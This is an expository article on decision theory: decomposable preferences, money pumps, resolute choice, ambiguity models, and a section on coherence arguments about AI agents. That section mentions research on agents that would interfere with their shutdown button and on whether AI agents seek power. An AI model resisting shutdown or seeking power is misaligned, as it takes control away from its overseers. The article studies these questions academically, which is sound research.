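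Halevy's general result uses a condition he calls *conditional decomposability*. It requires that if a person prefers a new contract to the old one given each of several mutually exclusive events, they also prefer it when they know that one of these events has occurred but not which. If everyone is resolute, has consistent preferences over time and satisfies this condition, speculative trade cannot happen. If either consistency or conditional decomposability fails, some combination of information and contracts makes such trade possible.

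To prove the first part, suppose it is common knowledge that everyone wants to trade. Then there is an event E that everyone recognises whenever it occurs, and on which everyone wants to trade. Each person may know more than that E has occurred, but they want to trade whatever else they learn. By conditional decomposability, they would also want to trade if they knew only that E had occurred. By consistency over time, everyone would have preferred from the start a contract with the new terms if E occurs and the old terms otherwise. The old contract was therefore not efficient, which contradicts the initial assumption. Halevy notes that his two conditions together imply decomposability for people's initial preferences.

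Alice goes wrong partly because she holds the old terms for dry weather fixed, although she would have replaced those too. If she took this into account, she would compare the whole old contract with the whole new one, and refuse the new one. If her preferences were decomposable, she wouldn't need this foresight, because a change that looked good in every case would also be good overall.

Galanis (2021) extended the analysis to people with convex preferences, which include several kinds of aversion to unknown probabilities. He showed that there is no speculative trade exactly when a weaker form of consistency over time holds, and that consequentialism is not required.

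### When some chances are unknown

The theorem about consistent plans assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs. Grant, Roorda and Yang also consider agents that have precise probabilities for some events but not others. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, an agent may give red a probability of 1/3 and "black or yellow" a probability of 2/3, without dividing the 2/3 between black and yellow.

Such an agent can still describe a bet as a kind of lottery in which some prizes are sets of possible outcomes. A bet that pays $100 on black gives $0 with probability 1/3 and something in the set {$0, $100} with probability 2/3. The lowest probability that the outcome belongs to a given set is the sum of the probabilities of all the prizes that lie wholly inside that set. The lowest probability of winning $100 is therefore 0 for the bet on black and 2/3 for a bet on "black or yellow". The function that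 assigns these lowest probabilities is called a *belief function*. If an act involves only events with known chances, its belief function is an ordinary probability distribution.

Grant, Roorda and Yang assume that the agent ranks acts only by their belief functions, much as a probabilistically sophisticated agent ranks them only by their lotteries. We can mix two belief functions in the same way as two lotteries, so betweenness still makes sense. They prove that the agent satisfies decomposability, for the events to which it assigns probabilities, if and only if its ranking of belief functions satisfies betweenness. The value v of an act then solves

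m₁U(Y₁, v) + … + mₖU(Yₖ, v) = 0,

where Y₁, …, Yₖ are the sets of outcomes the act may lead to and m₁, …, mₖ are their weights. This has the same form as the earlier equations for decomposable preferences, except that U assigns a utility to a whole set of outcomes.

Makim's violation of P2 depended on both her caution about the reactor's unknown chances and her aversion to disappointment. In the original example, she values the reactor under a Democrat by its worst outcome, which has a utility of 0. If she instead gives the worst and best outcomes equal weight, its utility is 0.5. With β = 1 and a utility of 0.87 for $1 billion, choosing the reactor whoever wins is then worth 0.5211, while choosing the wind farm under a Republican and the reactor under a Democrat is worth 0.5215. She therefore prefers the wind farm under a Republican whatever she plans for a Democrat, and her ranking of the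 four plans no longer violates P2.

Grant, Roorda and Yang (2025), in *Expected balanced uncertain utility*, build a full theory on this formula and derive it from axioms about preferences. They count an event as *decomposable* if the agent's preferences pass the decomposability test whenever one splits acts on that event. They then derive a probability for the decomposable events, without assuming in advance which events have known chances. The agent's caution about unknown chances can vary with the overall value of the act, as a disappointment-averse agent's utility function does.

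Oddly, this generality allows the agent to prefer an act that pays less in every state. Suppose the agent values a set of sums by its average and cannot say how likely each sum is. It prefers {$0, $8, $9, $10}, which averages $6.75, to {$0.01, $10.01}, which averages $5.01. But the act that leads to the second set may pay one cent where the other pays nothing, and $10.01 where the other pays $8, $9 or $10. Grant, Roorda and Yang could have excluded such preferences with a further axiom, but it would have forced the agent to ignore everything in a set except its worst and best members. They reply that the agent knows an act only by the sets of outcomes it may lead to. This defence is hard to reconcile with Savage's framework, where an act is a list of what happens in each state. Someone who could read both lists would have an obvious reason to prefer the act that pays more.

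### Imposing the axiom on some events only

If decomposability holds only for some events, the agent can safely plan branch by branch when its news is about those events. The theorem doesn't cover other news. Suppose the cautious bettor judges everything by the worst possible mix of balls in Ellsberg's urn, and her utility equals money. She will learn whether the ball is black, and can then pay $1 for a ticket that pays $100 unless it is red.

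| Plan | Expected gain under the worst mix |
|---|---|
| Never buy | $0 |
| Buy only if the ball is black | $0 |
| Buy only if the ball is not black | −$0.33 |
| Always buy | $65.67 |

Never buying is a consistent plan, because changing either choice alone doesn't improve it, but it is far from optimal. Even when she knows the ball is black and the ticket is certain to win, she is indifferent to buying, because she holds fixed her refusal to buy on yellow and still imagines an urn with no black balls. This problem doesn't arise if the signal reveals only whether the ball is red, because she satisfies the axiom for that event.

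Grant, Roorda and Yang explain why we should not expect the axiom to hold for an event like "black". Decomposability relies on separating what an act gives on an event from what it gives elsewhere. The bettor has a single probability for "black or yellow", so what she would win on black affects how she values the whole prospect, including what she would win on yellow.

It also helps to know how the events that satisfy the axiom relate to one another. A *sigma-algebra* is a collection of events that contains the event consisting of all states, the complement of every event in it, and the union of any finite or infinite sequence of its events. It therefore also contains the intersection of any such sequence. Standard probability theory defines probabilities on a sigma-algebra so that if A and B have probabilities, "A or B" and "A and B" do too.

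Economists first studied this question for P2. In 2014 Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer called an event *ideal* if P2 holds both for it and for its complement. In their theory, the agent has probabilities for ideal events and evaluates any act by finding the closest lower and upper bounds on its payoffs that depend only on ideal events. The agent assigns a utility to each pair of bounds and takes the expected value. The ideal events must form a sigma-algebra, because otherwise these bounds may not exist.

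Grant, Liu and Yang (2024), in *A Comment on "Expected Uncertain Utility"*, found two gaps in the theory. One was in Gul and Pesendorfer's proof that certain combinations of ideal events satisfy P2. The proof covered only acts that depend on ideal events, but the definition of an ideal event covers all acts. Grant, Liu and Yang filled this gap with a stronger continuity axiom. It requires that if an act stays ranked between two others as one of its events shrinks, it is still ranked between them in the limit.

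The second gap is that Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms do not ensure that a pair of bounds has the same utility in every state. In the counterexample, the states divide into two equally likely halves. The agent gives the lower and upper bounds equal weight on the first half, but weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the second. It satisfies all the axioms, but a chance of a prize at unknown odds adds 1/4 of the prize's value if confined to the first half and 1/6 if confined to the second. The theory's formula requires these amounts to be equal. A further condition, similar to Savage's P3, excludes the example. Under this condition, if a bet with unknown odds is as good as a sure sum, it must remain so when both are confined to the same ideal event.

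Denti and Pomatto (2024), in *On the events satisfying the sure-thing principle*, prove the sigma-algebra result under different assumptions. They let outcomes be mixed, as lotteries can, and require independence only for acts that give the same outcome in every state. Their continuity axiom is stronger than the one in the earlier proofs, but they do not need Savage's P4.

Part of their argument shows that if P2 holds for events A and B, it also holds for "A and B". Suppose two acts differ only where both events occur. The acts agree outside B, so P2 lets us change their common outcomes there without affecting the ranking. They also agree outside A, so we can do the same there. We can therefore change their common outcomes everywhere outside "A and B" without affecting the ranking, as P2 requires for this event.

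It is harder to show that P2 holds for the union of two events, A and B. Splitting an act first on A and then on B must give it the same value as splitting it first on B and then on A. Denti and Pomatto use theorems about functional equations to show that this is possible only if the values, after a suitable relabelling, are sums with separate terms for "A and B", "A only", "B only" and "neither". If two acts agree when neither event occurs, the last term is the same for both and cancels, so P2 holds for "A or B". Continuity then extends the result to infinite sequences of events.

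The argument for intersections fails for decomposability, because the axiom does not let us replace one set of common outcomes with another. Grant, Roorda and Yang therefore assume that the intersection of two decomposable events is decomposable, and acknowledge that this loses some generality. The assumption matters less for planning than for defining probabilities. Suppose A and B are decomposable and the agent will learn whether each of them occurs. If its plan is consistent on all four branches, applying the axiom to B shows that no combination of changes within A improves the plan, and likewise for changes outside A. Applying the axiom to A then shows that the plan is optimal, whether or not "A and B" is decomposable. The agent needs the extra assumption if it will learn only whether both events occurred.

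Halevy's two urns, the first with equal numbers of red and black balls and the second with an unknown mix, show that the assumption is restrictive. "The first ball is red" has a probability of 1/2. So does "the two balls have the same colour", because whatever colour comes from the second urn, the first matches it half the time. But the probability that both balls are red could be anything from 0 to 1/2, so a sigma-algebra of events with known chances cannot include both of the first two events. Someone who prefers to bet on the first urn violates decomposability for "the same colour", as the earlier exchange of bets showed, so the theory excludes that event. If their decomposable events concern only the first urn, the theory implies that they value a bet on "the same colour" like a bet on the unknown urn, even though its chance of winning is exactly one half.

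## Money pumps and coherence arguments about AI agents (2013–2026)

An agent with decomposable preferences can plan one branch at a time and find its best plan without maximising expected utility. Many AI safety researchers nevertheless expect capable AI agents to look like expected utility maximisers, because they think any other agent will sometimes choose a dominated strategy.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay for the online encyclopedia Arbital. One of his examples is a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator spends the money so that no other way of spending it would save more lives, he acts as if he had put a single price on a life. He buys the treatments that cost less than this per life saved, except any that are too large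 for his budget, and rejects those that cost more.

Yudkowsky's example with uncertainty is a variant of Allais's problem. A coin toss will give the agent either nothing or whatever a switch is set to give. Setting A gives $1 million for certain, and setting B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the agent has a 50% chance of $1 million and would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the toss rules out getting nothing, the agent prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back to A, where it would have been if the agent had paid nothing.

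As with the dealer in the earlier tree, only a myopic agent loses both pennies. A sophisticated agent pays neither, and a resolute one pays only the first, in exchange for a plan it prefers.

Arbital presents these examples as intuitive arguments, not proofs. Yudkowsky refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem* for the real argument. Under this theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that people could not see the remaining mistakes of a machine much more intelligent than they are, so the machine would look coherent to them.

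### Thornley's reply and the answers to it

Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI safety researchers usually cite and found none stating that agents choose dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about losses. *Dutch book* arguments, which show how a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone with inconsistent beliefs, constrain an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. Wald's theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley concludes that the case for this claim rests on money-pump arguments, whose assumptions may be false.

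Some replies to Thornley concerned the term "coherence theorem", which researchers had used loosely for any result that connects avoiding some kind of loss with some kind of consistency. Thornley responded that on a loose reading the theorems exist but do not support the prediction. Others replied that they had never expected capable agents to satisfy the axioms without exception, since an agent might violate them only in situations that never arise.

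A more substantial answer is that an agent with preferential gaps, which can avoid losses by remembering which options it has turned down, may look to an observer like one that finds the options equally good. This is true of a single series of choices, because any one choice between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album fits some complete ranking. The resemblance is weaker over many series. If the agent sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, even when a dollar is added to one of them, its choices don't fit indifference, because an indifferent agent would always take the option with the extra dollar.

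Wald's theorem also allows agents with complete preferences that don't maximise expected utility. The theorem concerns one decision problem at a time. In any single tree, a disappointment-averse agent's best plan maximises expected utility under one of the agent's local utility functions, so no other plan dominates it. An observer who saw the agent carry out that plan could not tell the agent from an expected utility maximiser, but could mispredict its choices in the next tree.

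Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the prediction more broadly. Harris's summary lists three claims that Bales considers false: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict how expected utility maximisers behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also cites Bales for the view that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can take considerable resources and bring limited benefits. It combines this point with Camara's results on intractable choice and concludes that maximising expected utility is not always a good use of an agent's resources.

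### Gustafsson's pump for independence

The money pump for independence in *Money-Pump Arguments* works on agents that know the whole decision tree in advance and use foresight. We can try it on the earlier disappointment-averse agent (β = 1, same utilities), which satisfies decomposability but violates independence.

The agent owns gamble 4 in its two-step form. Tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, and tickets 1 to 11 give a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, a dealer offers to leave if the agent pays a small fee. If the agent refuses and the draw yields one of tickets 1 to 11, the dealer offers to buy the agent's 10/11 chance for $1 million.

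As before, the agent would take the million at that point. If it refuses to pay, it therefore expects to end up with gamble 3, which it values at 0.0506. Suppose the fee lowers its utility by 0.001 on every ticket. Paying then leaves it with 0.0516, so it pays. But it could have kept gamble 4, worth 0.0526, by refusing both offers. The lawyer who bound the agent to its plan in the earlier tree made money in much the same way.

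Gustafsson needs six premises to conclude that the agent's preferences are irrational:

- *A small enough fee.* If an agent prefers one prospect to another, it still does when the better prospect becomes slightly worse.
- *Decision-tree separability.* Whether a choice at a node is rational does not depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach.
- *Backward induction.* The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at nodes that it can reach without choosing irrationally.
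- *Unexploitability.* A rational agent that knows the tree does not pay for something it could have kept by turning down every offer.
- *Possibility.* The agent could face this tree.
- *Invulnerability.* If some preferences force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The premise about the fee is unproblematic here because the agent's values allow for one. Backward induction also requires little in this tree, because the recommended first choice ends the exchange and the agent need not trust itself to choose well after a mistake.

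Some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, have questioned whether paying is a sign of irrationality. The agent cannot make its later self refuse the million, so in one sense it never had the option of keeping gamble 4 for free. Gustafsson answers that he is criticising the agent's preferences, not its first choice, which is sensible given those preferences. Those preferences are why the better plan is unavailable.

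Invulnerability to money pumps matters most for predictions about AI. A philosopher judging whether preferences are rational can appeal to any possible dealer who could exploit them, but predicting what a trained system will do depends on how often it meets such dealers and whether its losses are large enough to change it.

The pump assumes separability at the later node. The agent prefers $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million when those are its only prospects, but the pump requires it to have the same preference after a draw that would most likely have left it with nothing. Separability justifies this inference, as consequentialism does in Hammond's theorem. An agent that rejects separability can refuse the dealer's second offer, as it planned, and then has no reason to pay the fee.

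The pump works only against agents whose ranking of two lotteries reverses when both are mixed with a third. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem must also exclude agents who prefer X to Y but are indifferent between the mixtures. Gustafsson reduces this case to the previous one by making X slightly worse, so that the agent still prefers it to Y. The mixture containing X then becomes worse too and drops below the mixture containing Y, which is a reversal. This extension requires transitivity, a dominance condition, and completeness, which excludes preferential gaps. Thornley stresses that Gustafsson's case for independence relies on completeness. This is true of the version of independence that expected utility theory requires, but the pump against outright reversals doesn't need completeness.

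### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

Buchak defended Allais's choices in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. In her theory, an agent has probabilities, utilities and a risk function r, which describes how much a chance of doing better counts. For outcomes x₁, …, xₙ, listed from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², small chances of improvement count for little, and the agent is cautious. This is a rank-dependent theory, and the agent that squared its chances in the earlier coin example follows it.

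The philosopher R. A. Briggs objected in 2015 that agents who follow Buchak's theory can adopt a dominated strategy over a series of choices. For example, an agent might have r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million, and tickets 1 to 11 lead to a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, the agent values the plan to take the certain million at 0.5 and the plan to gamble at 0.5 × 0.99² + 0.5 × 0.10², or about 0.495. But if it judges the later choice afresh, it values the gamble at (10/11)², or about 0.83, and will take it. To prevent this, it will pay up to about 0.005 in utility beforehand to remove the gamble, although it could have had the full million on every ticket. Siniscalchi's agent gave up money for the same reason when it settled for $900,000.

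A disappointment-averse agent pays for the same kind of reason, so this objection does not distinguish the two theories. If both agents are resolute, however, the disappointment-averse agent can check its plan one branch at a time, while Buchak's agent generally can't, because rank-dependent preferences violate decomposability unless they reduce to expected utility. In the coin example, the agent saw no reason to change either half of its plan, although it would have preferred to change both.

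That mistake can also cost the agent money. Suppose it will receive $0.80 million whichever way the coin lands, but can exchange it after the toss for a 90% chance of $1 million. A dealer offers both gambles, one for heads and one for tails, in advance for $5,000. If the agent judges each later exchange while holding the rest of its plan fixed, it expects to make neither. It therefore compares a plan worth 0.80 with one worth 0.81 − 0.005 = 0.805 and pays the dealer, although it could have had both gambles for free.

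This is a money pump for decomposability that works without separability, but only on agents that reconsider their plans one branch at a time. An agent that compared all four plans would choose both gambles at the start and carry that plan out.

### Decomposability in place of independence

If we replace independence with decomposability, whether an agent can be money-pumped depends on how it treats its plans. Another of Gustafsson's money pumps, which directly targets Allais's choices, shows how this treatment makes a difference.

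An agent will hold gamble 3 if a fair coin lands heads and gamble 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, a dealer offers, for a fee, to exchange gamble 3 for gamble 4, or gamble 2 for gamble 1. An agent that makes Allais's choices afresh on each branch accepts either exchange. With or without the exchanges, the overall chances are 0.05 for $5 million, 0.50 for $1 million and 0.45 for nothing. The exchanges only add fees, so the agent would rather pay a smaller fee before the toss to avoid the offer.

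If the disappointment-averse agent is resolute, it judges both branches by the same local utility function. Its best plan has a value of about 0.335, where its indifference lines have a slope of about 9.3, below the critical slope of 10. The agent therefore prefers the riskier gamble on both branches, so it keeps gamble 2 and exchanges gamble 3 for gamble 4 if the fee is small enough. The dealer cannot charge it for two exchanges that cancel out, and the agent can still make Allais's choices when it faces each pair of gambles separately.

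Decomposability doesn't protect a consequentialist agent in this way. At each node, the agent considers only what it can still get, and it exchanges gamble 2 for gamble 1 on tails as well. Decomposability constrains how an agent's judgements about the branches fit together when it holds the rest of its plan fixed. A consequentialist agent doesn't make those judgements, so it has to satisfy independence to avoid losing money.

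A coherence argument built on decomposability therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the usual coherence argument does. It establishes only betweenness, and only if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and beliefs are probabilistic. Establishing a single utility function for all decision trees still requires separability.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses decision trees to study whether AI agents will seek power, and assumes that they maximise expected utility. At each choice node, such an agent moves to the subtree containing the lottery with the highest expected utility. A resolute agent with decomposable preferences does this too, but its local utility function can depend on the whole tree. If we see only the subtree, we may not know which function to use, and so may be unable to predict the agent's choice.

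### Can an agent keep to its plan?

Gustafsson spends a chapter on attempts to escape money pumps through resolute choice. He distinguishes six accounts of what happens when an agent adopts a plan, and rejects all of them:

| Account | What the agent does after adopting a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | Follows the plan even when it prefers not to | Acting against one's overall preference is irrational |
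| Revision | Changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it must give up its preferences to escape, the pump has shown that they were faulty |
| Constraint | Loses the ability to deviate | Losing that ability is an extra option, which the original tree did not contain |
| Second-order | Acts on a preference for being steadfast | That preference belongs among its ordinary preferences |
| Fine-grained | Treats keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | Having once adopted a plan is no reason to care about it |
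| Conservative | Keeps to the plan unless it prefers to deviate | Without a preference for the plan, deviating is not irrational |

Under resolute conditioning, which Grant, Roorda and Yang use in their theorem about consistent plans, the agent compares whole acts at each node by its initial ranking. It neither acts against that ranking nor revises it, so resolute conditioning does not quite fit any of these accounts. The first two objections in the table rest on the assumption that the agent's real preference at a node is the one it would have in a fresh choice.

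Gustafsson can still object that the agent gives weight to things that no longer matter. Once it has drawn one of tickets 1 to 11, what it would have received on tickets 12 to 100 is like a sunk cost. Many people will agree, and this is the best reason to accept separability. But the objection appeals directly to the idea that only the future counts, and the example of the dealer adds little support. Someone who already thinks that borne risks can matter will attribute the agent's loss to ignoring those risks. Cozic (2025), in *In what sense is normative decision theory a theory of rationality?*, asks more generally whether coherence among an agent's attitudes requires independence and the sure-thing principle.

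AI safety researchers discuss a similar idea under the name *updatelessness*. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best from its starting point and follows it even if later information would make another choice look better. In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays on tails, even though by then paying only loses it $100.

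Cases like this show that an agent may do better by violating separability even if it maximises expected utility. They give weaker support to resolute choice in Allais's tree, because the predictor makes the payoff on heads depend on what the agent would do on tails, which cannot happen in an ordinary tree with a fixed payoff on each branch. Someone could accept updatelessness in cases with predictors and still, in Allais's tree, ignore the 0.89 chance of nothing that they have just avoided.

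Gustafsson's objections also bear more on what rational agents should do than on what AI agents will do. He may be right that an agent gains a new option when it can bind itself to a plan. But before any dealer appears, a developer could build an agent that carries out its plans, and that agent would avoid the fees. The arguments about losses give a developer a reason to avoid agents that plan one way and act another, but they don't favour separability over resolve.

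### What decomposability presupposes

Decomposability also relies on assumptions of its own. The table separates what they do for planning from what they do for the formula that represents the agent's preferences:

| Assumption | What can go wrong in planning without it | What happens to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A plan can be worse than another although no single change improves it | One number per act cannot express the gaps |
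| Transitivity | There may be no best plan | No number can represent the ranking |
| Continuity | Nothing, if there are finitely many plans | There may be no numerical value v |
| Probabilistic beliefs | Nothing, for events on which decomposability holds | The terms do not split into probabilities and utilities, and betweenness need not follow |

The usual money pump argument for completeness exploits a preferential gap. Someone torn between a wedding album and a Fabergé egg starts with the album. They may exchange it for the egg, and then exchange the egg for the album minus a dollar. Making both exchanges loses them a dollar, but their preferences don't require them to make both. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down, under which a person who has exchanged the album for the egg keeps the egg.

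This policy violates separability, because the person could have taken the album minus a dollar if they had never owned the album. But it requires less of an agent than resolute choice does in Allais's tree. The person has no preference between the two remaining options, so the policy only settles which one they take. Resolute choice requires the disappointment-averse agent to turn down a million that it would prefer if it were choosing afresh.

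In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) generalises Thornley's policy. He starts from a rule in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, where Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Under Petersen's own rule, *dynamic strong maximality*, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. He proves that an agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds for naive choice, in which the agent keeps choosing its favourite remaining plan, provided that its plans don't affect the probabilities of events. It holds for sophisticated choice without that condition, and is almost immediate for resolute choice.

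John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences choose dominated strategies. *Why Not Subagents?* explains why one utility function cannot represent such gaps. If someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and has no preference between either and anchovy, treating "no preference" as equal utility would give pepperoni and mushroom the same utility. After Petersen's proofs, the argument shifted to whether an agent that avoids losses gradually fills in its gaps, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. He argues that trammelling does not happen when the agent has beliefs about the whole decision tree. He proves that when the agent does not know its tree, trammelling occurs only if new options appear, and that even then the number of mutually incomparable options limits it.

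Critics replied that what an agent does matters more than what its rule permits. Suppose an agent has no preference between an album and an egg. It can take the album now, or take the egg with a later chance to exchange it for the album plus a dollar. If it foresees that chance, it won't take the album now, so it takes the egg. On Petersen's account, the agent still has no preference between the album and the egg, because it may finish with either the egg or the improved album. The critics worry that it has moved from one kind of outcome to another for gain.

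This matters for the *shutdown problem*, the task of designing a useful agent that does not try to cause or prevent the pressing of its shutdown button. Thornley wants to use preference gaps between outcomes with different shutdown times, so that the agent won't give anything up to move from one to another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the assumptions behind his earlier result that many agents will interfere with the button. These assumptions include transitive preferences, preferences that do not depend on which options are available, and choice by backward induction. An agent that kept to earlier policies for their own sake might not meet all of these assumptions.

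Gaps cause a different difficulty for decomposability. Suppose the person torn between the egg and the album has a plan for a coin toss, and can change it on either side:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Current plan | Egg | Album |
| Change heads only | Album and $1 | Album |
| Change tails only | Egg | Egg and $1 |
| Change both | Album and $1 | Egg and $1 |

Changing both sides gives the same even chance of each object, plus a dollar. Changing one side makes one of the objects certain, and the person may be as torn about that as about the objects. They then have no reason to make either change alone, and miss the free dollar. Decomposability does not help, because its tests require the current plan to be at least as good as each partial change, and here it is neither better nor worse than either change, nor equally good. This can happen even if the person satisfies independence.

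Cases like this are called opaque sweetening. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the person must prefer the plan with the extra dollar, since it gives better outcomes with the same probabilities. It rejects the rival principle that one need not disprefer a gamble guaranteed not to give a worse outcome. If the paper is right, an agent with preference gaps has to compare whole plans, and the result that consistent plans are optimal does not carry over to plans that the agent merely has no preference for changing.

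Current AI systems may lack gaps in their preferences for reasons unrelated to avoiding losses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually collect human preference data by making people choose between two options, without letting them say that the options are incomparable. Forced answers can make a fully rational person appear to make random errors. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that AI agents fail to distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones, while people can notice the difference and often settle hard choices by deliberating. Completeness in an AI system may therefore be a product of how people built it rather than a sign of its capability.

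**Transitivity.** Gustafsson's money-pump argument against cyclic preferences is easier to accept than his argument for independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It owns A and can pay a small fee to keep it. If it refuses to pay, it may take B, and if it also refuses B, it chooses between A and C. It would choose C at the last step, so it would take B at the step before. It therefore pays the fee at the start to avoid ending up with B. This argument also uses separability. But even a resolute agent with these preferences has no best plan to carry out, because for every plan it could adopt, there is another it prefers.

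Gustafsson admits that his argument for continuity is only almost a money pump. Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, but refuse any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. A dealer can charge this person a fixed fee to remove an arbitrarily small risk. The person gets something for the fee, so this isn't a sure loss. Gustafsson describes a rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding the worst outcomes, and notes that it satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence without allowing a sure loss. An agent that follows this rule can also plan branch by branch, because independence is enough for that.

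Continuity may therefore be the easiest axiom for a capable agent to violate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* defends non-Archimedean utilities, in which one consideration can outweigh any amount of another. The drawback is that tiny probabilities of the most important outcomes can determine every choice.

**Probabilistic beliefs.** The pump with two cancelling exchanges also works against a bettor who makes Ellsberg's choices. On heads, she holds the bet on "red or yellow" and pays to exchange it for the bet on "black or yellow". On tails, she holds the bet on black and pays to exchange it for the bet on red. With or without the exchanges, she wins with probability one half whatever colour the ball is. As before, this assumes she judges each exchange afresh. If she is resolute, she can refuse the exchanges, but she can find her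 best plan branch by branch only if decomposability holds for the events she learns about.

### Outcomes that fit any behaviour

One objection applies to this whole debate. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if we apply it to whole histories of actions. For example, an agent that pays to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla has wasted its money if it cares about flavours and money, but not if it cares about making that series of exchanges. We can always assign a utility of 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to every other. No agent then violates the axioms, so showing that AI agents will maximise expected utility does not help us predict what they will do.

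Gustafsson replies that two outcomes count as different only if an agent may rationally prefer one to the other. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money pumped or having kept to a plan, so those facts do not create new outcomes. This restriction gives the axioms content, but it makes the result depend on what agents may rationally care about. For example, it may let Machina's mother treat a fair toss as part of the outcome without letting a gambler treat a risk that has passed that way.

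The reply doesn't transfer easily to AI. A trained system's preferences could depend on things that Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about, including its own past actions. Thornley answers that anyone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour must first specify what its preferences are about. Allais's choices would refute the claim that an agent maximises the expected utility of the money it ends up with, but no choices could refute the claim that it maximises the expected utility of its entire history.

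Decomposability needs the same restriction. Every expected utility maximiser satisfies decomposability, and if outcomes can include the whole history, every agent counts as an expected utility maximiser. Decomposable preferences differ from expected utility only if we describe what agents receive in the same terms, such as money, in all the decision trees they face.

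## Decomposable choice in planning algorithms and language models (1998–2026)

A planner's programmer has to decide in advance what counts as an outcome, and usually chooses a sum of money or reward. We can therefore check whether the planner's preferences are decomposable, and ask what the programmer can do if they aren't.

### Jaffray's cooperating selves

For an expected utility maximiser, the rest of a best plan is the best way to continue from any node the plan may reach. This property, *Bellman's principle*, lets the maximiser roll back a decision tree. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, first published in 1998, Jaffray (2013) looks for a substitute when the planner uses another criterion.

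His example combines Ellsberg's urn with a coin toss. Take the cautious bettor who judges everything by the worst possible mix of balls, and add some invented bonuses. She can stop or continue:

- If she stops, she gets $1, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- If she continues, she sees the coin before betting. After heads, she can bet $100 on red, or take $2 and bet $100 on black. After tails, she can bet $100 on red, or take $2 and bet $100 on yellow.

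Here, betting $100 on a colour costs nothing and pays $100 if the ball has that colour.

Stopping gives her a 1/3 chance of the $100 whatever the mix, so it is worth $34.33. If she continues, she will bet on red after either result, because there may be no black balls or no yellow ones, so continuing is worth only $33.33. A sophisticated bettor foresees this and stops. But if she continued and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, she would get a dollar more than by stopping, whatever happened.

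She could avoid the loss by comparing all plans at the start and keeping to the best one. Jaffray objects that even a medium-sized tree may have too many plans to compare, and that the planner may be unwilling to carry out choices she no longer likes. He describes the planner at each node as a separate self with its own criterion, and asks how much these selves must cooperate to avoid a dominated plan.

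His procedure uses expected value as a tool, although the planner does not maximise it:

1. Assign some positive probability to every state and find the plan with the highest expected gain by ordinary rolling back. No plan dominates this one, because a dominating plan would have a higher expected gain. Repeat with other probabilities to get a list of undominated plans.
2. Delete every choice that appears in none of the listed plans.
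3. Work back from the end of the tree. Each self tentatively picks a continuation by its own criterion. An earlier self may not combine the later selves' picks freely. It considers only continuations that come whole from one listed plan and include at least one of those picks.

The result is always a listed plan, so nothing dominates it. Jaffray also considers a weaker form of cooperation, *justifiable choice*, in which the selves carry out the first two steps and then roll back the reduced tree as usual. This already protects the planner from money pumps, because no undominated plan involves paying to return to an earlier position. But it can still combine parts of different undominated plans into a dominated one.

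In the coin example, the procedure deletes the option to stop. The bettor's later selves both pick red, so she continues and bets on red after either result, provided that plan is on the list. The plan is undominated, but at the start she values it at $33.33 and prefers betting on black after heads and yellow after tails, which she values at $35.33. The procedure never considers the plan she prefers because it contains neither of the later selves' picks. Coordinate ascent starting from the red plan would not find it either, because changing only one of the two bets lowers the plan's value to $17.67. She violates decomposability for the coin toss, even though she knows the coin is fair.

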